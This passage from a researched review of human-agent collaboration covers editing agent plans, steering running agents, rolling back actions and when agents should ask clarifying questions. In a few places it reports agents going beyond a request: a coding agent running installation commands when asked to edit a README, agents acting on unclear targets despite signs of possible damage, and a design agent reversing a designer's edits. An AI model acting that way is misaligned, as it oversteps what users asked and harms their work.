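- C (mathematics) takes the prices from A and works out the cost of four visits.
- D (mathematics) subtracts the result of B from the result of C.

The parent selects A and writes, "Find the official price page first, then use Saturday prices for Washington residents." So S₀ is {A} and P₀ \ S₀ is {B, C, D}. The planner receives A, the feedback and a list of the inputs and outputs that A must keep. It replaces A with two nodes, A₁, which finds the page, and A₂, which reads the three prices from it. AMBIPOM then connects A₂ to C, where A used to be. The new plan has five nodes, with B, C and D unchanged.

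Suppose the parent also wants to count parking, which the family would pay for only on days without a pass. With A selected, the planner can add a step that looks up the parking fee. But C is outside the selection and has no input for a parking fee, so the total doesn't include it. With feedback on the whole plan, the planner could add the step and change C at the same time.

### Easier editing, but no better plans

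He, Kim and colleagues tested the editor with 13 people from one industrial research lab. Each person had to correctly answer eight questions, such as the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books, using plans that could contain errors. For four questions, they had basic tools: written feedback on the whole plan and simple changes to the graph. For the other four, they could also give feedback on a selected part and merge or split nodes. About half used the basic tools first.

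The 13 participants got 37 of 52 answers right (71.2%) with the basic tools and 33 of 52 (63.5%) with the advanced ones. Their plans scored 2.90 out of 3 for completeness with the basic tools and 2.81 with the advanced ones. A difference of four answers among 13 people could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the advanced tools improved the answers or the plans. Participants did find editing easier with the advanced tools, rating the mental effort of changing the graph at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, against 4.4 with the basic tools. They took about eight minutes per question with either set of tools.

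Participants usually combined kinds of edit, using written feedback for large changes and then fixing details by hand. Rewriting the whole plan took little effort, but one participant compared it to "rolling a dice" and worried that it would blow up the plan. Changing the graph by hand was predictable but tedious, and nobody chose it as their favourite method overall. In 169 of their 178 messages, participants told the planner what to do, as in "split this node". In the other nine, they described a problem and left the solution open. So participants usually had to work out the repair themselves, even when a model carried it out.

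Participants also did less checking as the sessions went on, which lasted between 70 and 171 minutes. Early on, they recalculated figures and opened intermediate results. Later they often accepted an answer that looked plausible, although they had rated themselves as fairly careful checkers at the start. He, Kim and colleagues attribute this to fatigue. They also report that trust rose, from 3.6 out of 7 for language models in general to 5.5 for automatic merging and splitting. Those ratings come from different questions, so the rise is less certain than the decline in checking. A user who has spent an hour improving plans may judge the last one poorly.

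### Why rewriting everything gave better answers

To see how well a model follows feedback, He, Kim and colleagues took 200 correct plans and broke them in known ways, for example by removing a step. This gave 1,150 broken plans, each with an instruction for undoing the damage. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then tried to repair them. For the 250 broken plans about mathematics, they also ran the repaired versions to see whether the answers came out right:

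| Repair needed | Rewrite the whole plan | Rewrite the selected part | Rewrite the selected part with the whole plan in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% | 38% |
| Change a step's description | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| Change a step's agent | 86% | 80% | 72% |
| Merge two steps in sequence | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| Merge two parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% |
| All repairs | 84% | 54.5% | 65.7% |

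These figures leave out the few rewritten parts that wouldn't fit back into their plans. The gap between 84% and 54.5% comes almost entirely from two kinds of repair, adding a step and merging parallel steps. The two methods did about equally well on the other three.

Both difficult repairs tend to affect connections outside the selection, as the parking fee did. When the planner rewrote only a part, it wasn't given the rest of the plan and had to keep the same inputs and outputs. Giving it the whole plan raised accuracy on these two repairs to 38% and 40%, so missing information was part of the problem. When the planner was allowed to change the inputs and outputs, overall accuracy fell to 18.7%, or to 50.6% when it was also given the whole plan. The likely reason is that if the planner renames an output inside the selection, it can't update the steps outside it that still use the old name,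 whereas a planner that rewrites everything can change both together.

The comparison also favours whole-plan rewriting for a reason unrelated to scope. Only the whole-plan instructions identified steps by number, while the others referred only to the selected region.

Rewriting only part of the plan left every step outside that part unchanged. But rewriting the whole plan also left 97–100% of the other steps unchanged, depending on the repair. Participants' fear that a full rewrite would wreck the plan seems exaggerated, at least for exact instructions like those in the benchmark. Vaguer requests might well do more damage. An interface could address both concerns by rewriting the whole plan and marking what changed, which one participant asked for.

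He, Kim and colleagues also tried having the model write a list of small edits for the software to apply in order. Users can inspect the list, and the method worked well for changing a description or an agent. But overall it led to right answers in only 55.3% of cases. An early mistake in the list could spoil the edits that followed.

Users may have fewer faulty plans to repair as models improve. When the researchers had models write the 200 plans, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty ones and another 16 that the software couldn't read, while the newer GPT-5-mini produced five faulty ones. If that continues, users will have less reason to fix a plan's logic and more reason to check it for things only they know, such as when they are free.

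### Do people trust the right plans?

The largest experiment here, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), analysed how 248 people worked online with an earlier generation of agent, an assistant based on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The assistant's success rates are outdated, but how people responded to its plans is still of interest. Participants did six everyday tasks in a simulation, including exchanging money, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. They were split into four groups of about 60, according to whether they could edit the plan and whether they could correct the agent's actions during execution.

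Three of the six original plans had flaws. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions under step 2, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. To fix this, participants had to split step 2 into two steps. Everyone who couldn't edit the plan failed the task. Among those who could, only 10% succeeded in one group and 13% in the other.

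Editing also damaged good plans. The alarm plan was correct, and 95% of participants with no control got the right result, compared with 75% of those who could edit only the plan. Across all six tasks, the success rate was 54% when participants had no involvement, 47% when they were involved only in planning, 53% when they were involved only in execution and 56% when they were involved in both. None of these overall differences was statistically significant. Participants who worked on the plans reported more mental effort and frustration, and felt less confident in the plans.

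He, Demartini and Gadiraju expected editing to make people more critical, so they measured whether participants trusted the right plans. A judgment counted as correct if the participant trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. On average, about 50% of judgments were correct in all four groups. A person who trusted all six original plans without reading them would also score 50%, and the results for individual tasks suggest that many participants did nearly that. Between 75% and 97% trusted the sound plans, but only 3% to 27% distrusted the flawed ones. One participant mostly left the plans unchanged because "they looked fine".

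The flaws were hard for a layperson to spot, though. The currency plan covers everything the user asked for and fails only because of a rule about steps and actions that participants had just learned in a tutorial. Current agents can take many actions per step, so this problem has mostly gone away. People might more easily spot flaws that involve things they already know about, such as a plan to visit the aquarium on a day when the children are at school.

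Professionals skim plans as well. Of the ten software practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed, six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or approved them with little review, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. This can be reasonable. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line, and others knew they could undo the work. But one practitioner said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved half an hour during deployment. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, though that figure doesn't show whether they reject the right ones.

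Part of the problem is what plans contain. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that plan files in open-source projects mostly list implementation steps, the files to change and the tests to run. It found none that were used to clarify requirements. Felder and colleagues point out that a list of steps doesn't show which steps rest on guesses. One of their interviewees had received a plan that couldn't be carried out because of a network restriction recorded deep in another team's wiki.

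Their own system, Waypoint, shows the agent's assumptions and decisions next to the steps, along with the tests the finished work must pass. Users can challenge each item separately. In a trial with 16 developers, participants spent longer reviewing than with the built-in plan modes of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They reported more control, and more of their changes concerned what the software should do and how to verify it. The extra time seems to have gone into the right questions, although feeling more in control doesn't show that the software was better. In the aquarium plan, this approach would add a line such as "Assumes weekday visits by a family from outside Washington State", which the parent could correct in a few seconds.

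## How can a person and an agent share the work while it runs?

Some decisions come up only after the agent has started. A parent may accept a plan that includes the step "look up the day prices" and then see on the ticket page that Saturday costs more than Tuesday. Co-execution lets the parent then redirect the agent, do a step by hand, correct a result or return to a point before a mistake. After any of these, the agent has to work out which of its earlier work is still valid, and many of the difficulties come from this.

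### Redirecting a running agent

A user of Claude Code can send the agent a message while it works or interrupt it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a message joins a queue, and the agent reads it as soon as the tools it is running finish. An interruption discards the rest of the agent's current turn, so the agent may have to redo some of its thinking. A parent who wants the prices in a different order can queue a message, but one who sees the agent heading for the wrong payment page should interrupt. In one case from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, a user asked for a change to a README file, the text that introduces a software project, but the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

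After a user stops the model, a tool may still return a result, and the server may still hold output from the old run. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each version of a run its own permission to publish output or change the application's state. When the user revises the task, the system first withdraws the old version's permission, then passes on any completed work that the new version can reuse. In a replay of recorded interruptions to coding agents, the system let no outdated output through.

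The agent still has to act on the new instruction. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 165 web tasks by withholding part of each request until the agent was 60% of the way through a run. In one task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user added that the trip should start from a place called Randyland. In a failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong trip. In a successful run, it changed the field and had the map recalculate before answering.

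When the late message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models tested, met the full request in 55% of tasks, compared with 13% when it never received the message. Only one task went from success to failure. Zou and colleagues mainly compare interrupted runs with runs that never got the update, so the other 45% includes tasks the model might have failed anyway. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may cope better. Still, the map example shows why it is useful to check the page the agent is working on, as well as its reply, after changing an instruction.

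### Taking over and handing back

Sometimes doing a step is easier than describing it. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CowPilot*, built a browser extension that lets a person and an agent take turns on the same web page:

1. The agent highlights the button or field it wants to use and explains why.
2. The user has up to five seconds to pause or reject the action. If they do neither, the agent goes ahead.
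3. A user who objects can click and type on the page as usual while CowPilot records what they do.
4. A language model filters out irrelevant clicks and rewrites the rest in the format of the agent's own actions.
5. The user presses "resume", and the agent chooses its next action with both sets of actions in view.

If the parent switches the ticket page to Saturday, the agent can see the change in the record but not the reason for it, so it could still go back to a weekday when it looks up the youth price. Magentic-UI relies more on the user to explain. Mozannar and colleagues describe an interface that asks a user who takes over the browser to tell the agent about any changes. The user can include the reason in that message, but has to remember to send it.

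On 27 web tasks, CowPilot's agent, running on GPT-4o, succeeded 48% of the time alone and 95% of the time when a person could step in. On average, the person took 1.1 of the 7.5 steps. People working without the agent succeeded 89% of the time and needed about ten steps. With a much weaker model, the person did almost half the steps, and success fell to 81%, below the rate for people working alone. The people in this test were three of the researchers, who knew the tool well, so other users might not step in as effectively.

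In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave CowPilot to 20 people, who each did ten set tasks and ten of their own. Participants stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing, got stuck, or couldn't operate part of a website, such as a drop-down menu. They also stepped in to express preferences. Some hadn't thought to name a brand of toothpaste until they saw the agent choosing one. It's unclear how much of the work people did, because the paper's averages imply about 500 human steps, but its overall count is 1,476.

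The researchers also measured the handback rate, the share of takeovers after which the agent acted at least once more. They combined this with how often, how much and when people intervened, and sorted the participants into four groups:

| Style | When the person steps in | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely, and usually late | The person tends to finish the task |
| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | Person and agent take turns |
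| Hands-off | Almost never | The agent finishes most tasks alone |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | The person hands control back |

Huq and colleagues set the number of groups at four in advance, and 20 people are too few to show that these are the main ways of working. A low handback rate is also hard to interpret, because it can mean either that someone made the final payment by hand, as planned, or that they lost patience with the agent.

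### Assigning steps and correcting results in Cocoa

People can also decide in advance which steps to do themselves. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2024) presents a document editor in which researchers divide the work with an agent that searches and summarises scientific papers. The design borrows from computational notebooks, in which a programmer runs one block of code, checks the output and fixes any problems before running the next.

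In Cocoa, a researcher highlights a question in their notes, and the agent proposes several plans. The plan they choose appears in the document as a list of steps, each with a switch that assigns it to the agent or the researcher. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know how agents could ask people for feedback. The agent lists relevant topics, then Cocoa pauses so that she can pick a few papers she already knows are useful. The agent uses these papers to guide its search. She deletes irrelevant papers from the results and adds ones the agent missed, and the agent continues from the corrected list.

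If she changes and reruns an earlier step, Cocoa reruns the later ones with the new output. Steps have to run in order because each may need the results of the one before. If the later steps no longer make sense after an edit, Cocoa replaces them. With the aquarium tickets, the parent could correct the youth price and have the agent redo the sum without repeating the searches.

Feng, Pu and colleagues compared Cocoa with an ordinary chat window beside the same document editor. Both used the same agent, running on GPT-4o. Sixteen doctoral students and postdocs worked on questions from their own projects, spending about 25 minutes with each system. The ratings here are medians on a five-point scale, and p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none:

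| Measure | Cocoa | Chat | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability | 4 | 3 | 0.005 |
| Ease of use | 4 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Usefulness | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Time spent inspecting output | 33.6% | 54.1% | below 0.001 |
| Time spent working on results | 15.2% | 3.1% | below 0.001 |
| Time spent planning | 21.5% | 17.4% | 0.33 |

No participant found Cocoa less steerable than the chat window. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed (32.6%, misprinted as 36.5% in the paper's table) and changed who would do 15 of them. On average, the agent's steps returned 12.9 items, such as papers or topics, and participants deleted 2.1 of them.

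The steerability rating measures how strongly people agreed with the statement "I could easily steer the system towards doing something helpful." *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) defines steerability differently, as an agent's ability to expose and respond to a person's control signals throughout a task. A researcher could measure that by counting how often the agent followed a correction. The Cocoa rating doesn't show this, or whether the corrections were good. Participants found the results no more useful than those from the chat window, and the study didn't grade the finished work. One of Cocoa's creators also ran the sessions, which may have made participants more generous.

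The drop in inspection time is also ambiguous. Feng, Pu and colleagues see it as a shift from passive reading to active involvement, but people also find mistakes by reading, so participants may have checked less carefully, or just as carefully while editing. The chat window had no editable plan, and participants couldn't use it to assign steps or run them one at a time, so the study can't show which of these features made Cocoa feel more steerable.

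Seven of the 16 then used Cocoa in their own research for a week. In the lab, most had given every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. During the week, they kept more steps for themselves, including close reading, experiments and decisions about a project's direction. One participant often kept the last step because it concerned the main innovation, and they didn't trust the agent with something nobody had done before. Another had the agent find key papers, then added notes from their own interviews and had the agent propose ideas based on both. These seven had volunteered to continue, so they may have liked Cocoa more than the others did. Even so, the change suggests that people may want to keep more of the work than short lab sessions show.

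### Stopping after each step or letting the agent run

Cocoa users could run a plan one step at a time or let the agent continue until it reached a step assigned to them. Some preferred to pause between steps so they could check a list of papers before the agent used it, or avoid paying for later steps they might have to rerun. The pauses also let them change the plan. Others preferred continuous execution because the agent could start the next step while they read the last result. One pointed out that if nothing needed changing, the work was already further ahead.

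Which method is faster depends on whether the user keeps up. Suppose a plan has five steps, each of which takes the agent three minutes, and the user needs two minutes to read each result. The table shows when the correct final result is ready, assuming that corrections take no time and the agent has to redo everything that depends on them:

| Method | No errors | Error in the first result |
|---|---|---|
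| Stop after each step | 23 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Run continuously, read along | 15 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Run continuously, read at the end | 15 minutes | 29 minutes |

A user who reads along finds the error at minute 5, when the agent has spent two minutes on the second step. Those two minutes are lost, but pausing after every step would take longer. A user who returns at the end finds the error at minute 17, and the agent then has to repeat four steps. So continuous execution is the fastest method here if the user reads along, and the slowest if the user reads the results only at the end.

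The calculation assumes that the agent can redo any step. If the second step is buying the passes, the agent may spend the money in the two minutes before the user notices the error. It makes sense to let the agent continue while it's looking up prices and stop it before it pays.

### Going back to an earlier point

When an error has already affected later work, the user may want to return to the point where it began. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) proposes letting users of coding agents change or reject a single action in the trace without losing progress they have already checked. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool that lets developers rewind a team of agents by editing the messages between them.

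AGDebugger saves a checkpoint of every agent's state before the team processes each message. For the browser agent, WebSurfer, the checkpoint includes the web address and the position on the page. When a developer edits an old message, AGDebugger restores the matching checkpoint and continues from there on a new branch. The old branch stays visible, so the developer can compare what happened with and without the edit.

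In the first part of the study, six people looked for errors in two failed runs by Magentic-One. The runs contained 71 and 90 messages, and people read for an average of about ten of their 15 minutes before trying an edit. Eight other people then received a summary of the errors and had 30 minutes to repair one of the runs. In one run, Magentic-One had to find how many at bats the New York Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had that season. Participants made 24 edits, 14 of which made an instruction more specific. The others simplified an instruction or changed the plan.

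They rated rewinding 4.9 out of 5, but only two of the eight got the agents to the right answer. People can value a control highly even when it rarely gets them the result they want, which is another reason to be careful with Cocoa's steerability rating. The tasks were ones these agents consistently failed, so the result doesn't show how often rewinding would help with ordinary errors.

Both successful participants had edited messages near the start. One told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort a table before reading from it. Later edits seemed to have less effect, perhaps because the agents were still responding to everything earlier in the conversation. Some participants asked WebSurfer to do several things at once, though it could handle only one. Because a model can respond differently each time, participants often couldn't tell whether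 an edit had worked. Epperson and colleagues suggest running the same edit several times to find out.

Rewinding restores what the agent knew, but it can't always undo what the agent did. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide actions into four types:

| Type of action | What it takes to undo | Aquarium example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing, because the action changed nothing | Reading the ticket page |
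| Reversible | An exact reversal | Creating a file of prices |
| Compensable | A partial repair, at some cost | Making a booking that has a cancellation fee |
| Irreversible | No acceptable repair exists | Buying passes with no refund |

They define the cost of adapting to a new request as the repairs needed plus the work the agent throws away. To keep this low, their method finds the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. The agent returns to the step just before that action (k* = i − 1, where i is the action's number), undoes what it can of the later steps and continues. This is the latest step that removes the conflict, so going back further would waste more work. In tests with simulated tools, the results were about as good as starting again, and the agent discarded 14.6 times fewer steps.

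Suppose the agent has read the prices, saved them in a file, bought passes that it can cancel for a fee, and then reserved a parking space. The parent now decides that the family will visit only once, so the agent goes back to just before it bought the passes. It keeps the file and pays the fee to cancel the passes, but it also cancels the parking space, which the family may still need.

The method also misses conflicts that exist only in what the agent has read. If the parent says "we'd go on Saturdays" before the agent buys anything, the method finds nothing to undo, because reading weekday prices changed nothing in the outside world. The agent still has to recognise that those prices are wrong when it makes its new plan. The agent that left the wrong starting point in the map had a similar problem.

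### Working at the same time

A person and an agent can also work side by side without pausing. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in Figma, a design program, using an agent whose work appeared on the canvas as it happened. In their first study, with ten professional designers, the agent couldn't tell its own changes from the designer's. It sometimes misread or reversed the designer's edits, and designers who experienced this stopped intervening.

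For the second study, the researchers built a new agent, CLEO, that tracks who made each change. CLEO revises its plan only if the designer's edit conflicts with it or suggests a new direction. Twelve designers used CLEO to make web pages, then watched recordings of their sessions and explained what they had been doing. The researchers classified their behaviour during each of the 255 requests they gave CLEO:

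| What the designer did | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Watched CLEO work | 70.2% |
| Left it alone and did something else | 69.4% |
| Worked on the design at the same time | 33.7% |
| Gave a new instruction | 26.7% |
| Stopped it early | 7.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because designers often did several of these during one request. In 29.8% of requests, they left CLEO alone throughout.

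Designers usually handed off the work when they knew what CLEO could do and had more important work of their own. If they were unsure of its abilities, they watched to see how well it would do, sometimes without correcting problems. They gave instructions when a change was easy to put into words, and joined in when it was easier to show, as with the spacing between elements. They stopped CLEO if they thought it couldn't do the task or didn't know how to help it.

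Designers acted because of poor work by CLEO in 15.3% of requests and because of a misunderstanding in 10.6%. They also acted because they wanted to see or use a result early (14.5%), were ready to refine the details (9.8%), or got an idea from CLEO's unfinished work (4.3%). A more capable agent would probably need fewer corrections, but designers could still join in for the last three reasons. Son and colleagues built CLEO to encourage this kind of collaboration and didn't compare it with another agent in the second study, so designers might join in less often with other agents.

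Designers joined in in several ways, and each called for a different response from CLEO. Some finished a part that CLEO hadn't started, so it should drop that step. Others copied its unfinished work to develop separately, and wanted it to leave the copy alone. Others changed one element to show CLEO what to do with the rest. The agent has to infer which of these the person intends, and the edit alone may not be enough to tell. If a parent changes one ticket price in a shared spreadsheet, they may be correcting a typing error, or they may have noticed that every price is for the wrong day.

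## When should an agent stop and ask?

An agent that can't tell what a user's edit means can either guess or ask. Asking takes the agent little time, but it interrupts the user. If the agent asks about everything, the user has little reason to delegate the task.

### A rule for interrupting

Horvitz compared the expected value of acting for the user with the expected value of doing nothing. LookOut, the calendar add-on, acted only if the probability that the user wanted an appointment was high enough that acting had the higher expected value.

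The same reasoning gives a simple rule for questions. Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, a the chance that the person's answer prevents the error, L the loss if the error goes through, and c the cost of interrupting. If the agent goes ahead, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the expected loss is p(1 − a)L, plus c for the interruption. Asking is better when p(1 − a)L + c is less than pL, which simplifies to

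p × a × L > c.

Suppose a wrong guess would waste L = 60 minutes, an answer prevents the error a = 80% of the time, and an interruption takes c = 1 minute. At a 5% chance of error, asking saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes on average, which is more than the interruption takes, so the agent should ask. At a 1% chance, asking saves only 0.48 minutes, so the agent should carry on. The break-even chance of error is p = c/(aL) = 1/48, or about 2.1%.

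Horvitz's own analysis has two thresholds, which separate three regions that Mutlu labels "act", "ask" and "wait" in a university lecture. Waiting is best when the system has little confidence that the user wants anything, which makes it a suitable option for an assistant that the user hasn't called on. An agent with a task must eventually act or ask, so one threshold between those two is enough here.

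LookOut also kept c low by removing its question after a while if the user ignored it. The question stayed longer when the user was more likely to want help.

### Irreversible actions and poor estimates

L is usually higher when the agent can't undo an action. Suppose the parent considers buying the wrong non-refundable passes as bad as losing ten hours. The break-even point then falls to 1/480, about 0.2%, so a 1% chance of error now justifies a question. The agent also has to ask before it pays. Permission prompts make an agent stop before certain actions, however sure it is.

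Agents don't seem to adjust their behavior much to the stakes. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five configurations of coding agents on vague instructions for managing software systems, varying how clear the instruction was, how precisely it identified its target and how much damage a mistake could do. Signs of possible damage had only a weak effect on what the agents did. When agents acted on the wrong target, it was mainly because the instruction hadn't made the target clear.

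The rule also depends on p, which the agent may misjudge. If the true chance of error is 5% but the agent believes it is 1%, it stays silent and loses 1.4 minutes on average. If the true chance is 1% but the agent believes it is 5%, it asks and wastes about half a minute on average. With the non-refundable passes, wrongly staying silent at a 5% chance of error loses 23 minutes on average, while a needless question still wastes at most one minute. An agent with unreliable estimates should therefore lean towards asking before a serious step.

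### How systems set the threshold

Magentic-UI relies on a written instruction instead of calculating any of this. Its Orchestrator works from a short description of each team member, including the user. According to the description of the user, the Orchestrator should ask them for help or clarification during the work only after other agents have failed. Mozannar and colleagues chose this wording by testing the system informally. They point out that there is no ground truth for when an interruption is right, so they had nothing to optimise the wording against.

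This rule limits interruptions, but it depends on the agents detecting a failure. The Orchestrator may ask the parent for help if WebSurfer can't open the ticket page. But if WebSurfer finds Tuesday's prices, it has completed its step, so neither agent asks whether the family meant Saturday.

Other systems use a numerical rating to decide when to ask. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), before each action, the agent rates how much the request leaves open. A rating of 0 means only one solution is correct, 0.5 means the agent would be guessing at a preference the user probably has, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent has to ask if the rating reaches a fixed cut-off. It rates its confidence in its own action separately, which is useful because a parent can say which day they want but may not know how to work a broken menu on the website.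 In the rule's terms, a is high for the first problem and low for the second. However, the fixed cut-off ignores L, so the agent asks about a file name at the same level of doubt as it asks about a payment.

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, is closer to Horvitz. Its method considers what each tool setting could be, and uses the expected value of a question to decide what to ask and when to stop asking. *CONTRA* (2026) limits a coding agent to five questions. It first searches widely for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves, then filters out the unnecessary ones. With all four coding agents tested, this gave a better balance of necessary and unnecessary questions than letting the model decide for itself.

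### Do agents notice what is missing?

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 500 real software problems whose descriptions human reviewers had judged complete. GPT-4o shortened each description, mostly by cutting details such as code and error messages. Agents then worked from the full description, the short one, or the short one with a simulated user they could question. The simulated user, also GPT-4o, answered only from the full description and a list of the files to change.

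When the instructions required them to ask questions, all six models solved more problems than with the short description alone, but fewer than with the full description. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 89% of its own rate with full descriptions, while Llama 3.1 70B's was 54% of its own.

The researchers then made questions optional and gave agents full or short descriptions at random. Neutral instructions said that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and strong ones said that asking was critical to success:

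| Model | Instructions | Failed to ask when details were missing | Asked when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Neutral | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Strong | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Neutral | 57% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 100% | 0% |

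When encouraged to ask questions, Llama asked about nearly everything, whether or not it needed to. Only Claude Sonnet 4 got better at both asking when it needed to and not asking when it didn't. The test covered only the first three turns of each run, so it missed any later questions.

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, also used problems with details removed, and had one agent write the code while another watched for missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could ask questions. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the paper, adds that the model solved 54.8% when it couldn't ask and 70.4% when it had the full description, so the pair made up for almost all of the drop caused by the missing details.

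It asked questions on 69% of the problems, about three each time. It solved 77% of the rest, roughly the same as the agent that couldn't ask, so it seems to have been right not to ask. The same set-up with another model, Kimi K2.6, asked on 87% of problems and averaged 8.7 questions. It too solved 69.4% overall. The extra questions would have taken up a real user's time without an obvious benefit, although the two models may have needed different amounts of help.

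Both experiments remove details from descriptions that were once complete, so every missing detail has an answer. Real users may not have an answer yet. A parent, for example, may not have decided which day to go. Simulated users also never get annoyed or step away, so these studies are better at testing whether agents find good questions than at measuring how much the questions annoy users or delay the work.

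### What makes a question useful

A question is worth asking only if the person can answer it and the agent couldn't have found the answer itself. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions. Qwen 3 Coder asked six, some about things it could have read in the code, and got only slightly more information. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that the person reporting a problem wouldn't know. For such a question, *a* is close to zero, so under the rule the agent shouldn't ask, however likely an error is.

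An agent may also need to ask when a request is vaguely worded. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a request to "organize" a list without specifying how. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about the structure of the items and took three turns to get to the order. CodeLlama-70B sorted the list by ID without asking.

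### Gaps that appear during the work

An agent can't ask about a gap in a task until it reaches that gap. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps or contradictions. One task is to find the number of "quick" pit stops in a set of racing data, but the request doesn't define "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague, who answers only questions about the gaps.

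Trinh and colleagues score the questions on precision, the share of questions that address a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about. They combine the two as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so its F1 is 14.5%.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but 39% when it had to decide whether to ask for what was missing. On the programming tasks, its success fell from 69% to 9%. In the database tasks it asked for 61% of the missing details, but a correct solution needs all of them. If a task had four missing details and the model had an independent 61% chance of asking for each, it would ask for all four in about 14% of attempts.

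Newer models do much better. In Scale Labs' December 2026 ranking for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Opus 4.6 scored 38, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77 and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 80. Scale Labs doesn't label the score as task success or F1, but an agent must find most of the gaps to do well on either. Trinh and colleagues also improved a smaller model by rewarding it for good questions in training, and its gains on one kind of task carried over to the other.

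Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database requests when it had access to the databases, but only 11% when it didn't. Most of the gaps weren't visible until it started working, so an agent that asks all its questions at the start would miss them.

### Asking early, late or all at once

Waiting has a price too. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed one piece of information from each of 84 task descriptions and supplied it at a set point in the run, whether or not the agent had asked. They reason that an answer loses value as the agent commits to work that depends on it:

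V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)).

Here V(t) is the value of the answer at time t, and C(t) is the share of actions so far that depend on the missing information. As C(t) rises, a falls in the rule for interrupting. If an error would waste 60 minutes and has a 5% chance of happening, a question that would save 2.4 minutes at the start saves at most 0.96 minutes once C(t) reaches 60%, which is less than the one minute the interruption takes.

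On a set of short tasks with various tools, the share that agents solved in at least one of three attempts was:

| When the information arrived | What the user wanted produced | Which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal helped a lot 10% of the way through a task but little by halfway. Information about the data helped less from the beginning and made almost no difference after 30%. Some of these groups are small, so the dip to 25% may be chance. Gulati and colleagues conclude that any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none. But in their own results, agents on one set of programming tasks solved 68% when they learned of a missing rule 90% of the way through, compared with 56% when they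 never learned it.

When the researchers let models decide when to ask questions on simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first halfway through, which is late for a question about the goal. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question in 100 sessions.

Users who want an agent to ask more questions may still not want it to interrupt them more often. Asking several questions together helps, because much of the time lost to an interruption is spent breaking off and getting back to work. Suppose that takes 45 seconds and each answer takes another 15. If an agent has three questions, each about a choice with a 1.5% chance of error, and asking each would save 0.72 minutes on average, none is worth a one-minute interruption alone. Asking all three together takes 1.5 minutes and saves 2.16, so the agent should do that.

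At the start, the agent can ask the parent questions about the goal, such as which day they want to visit and whether they live in Washington State. It will only discover later that it can't find the youth price. It can then carry on with the passes and save that question for the next pause, unless it is about to pay for something.

### Alarms based on behaviour

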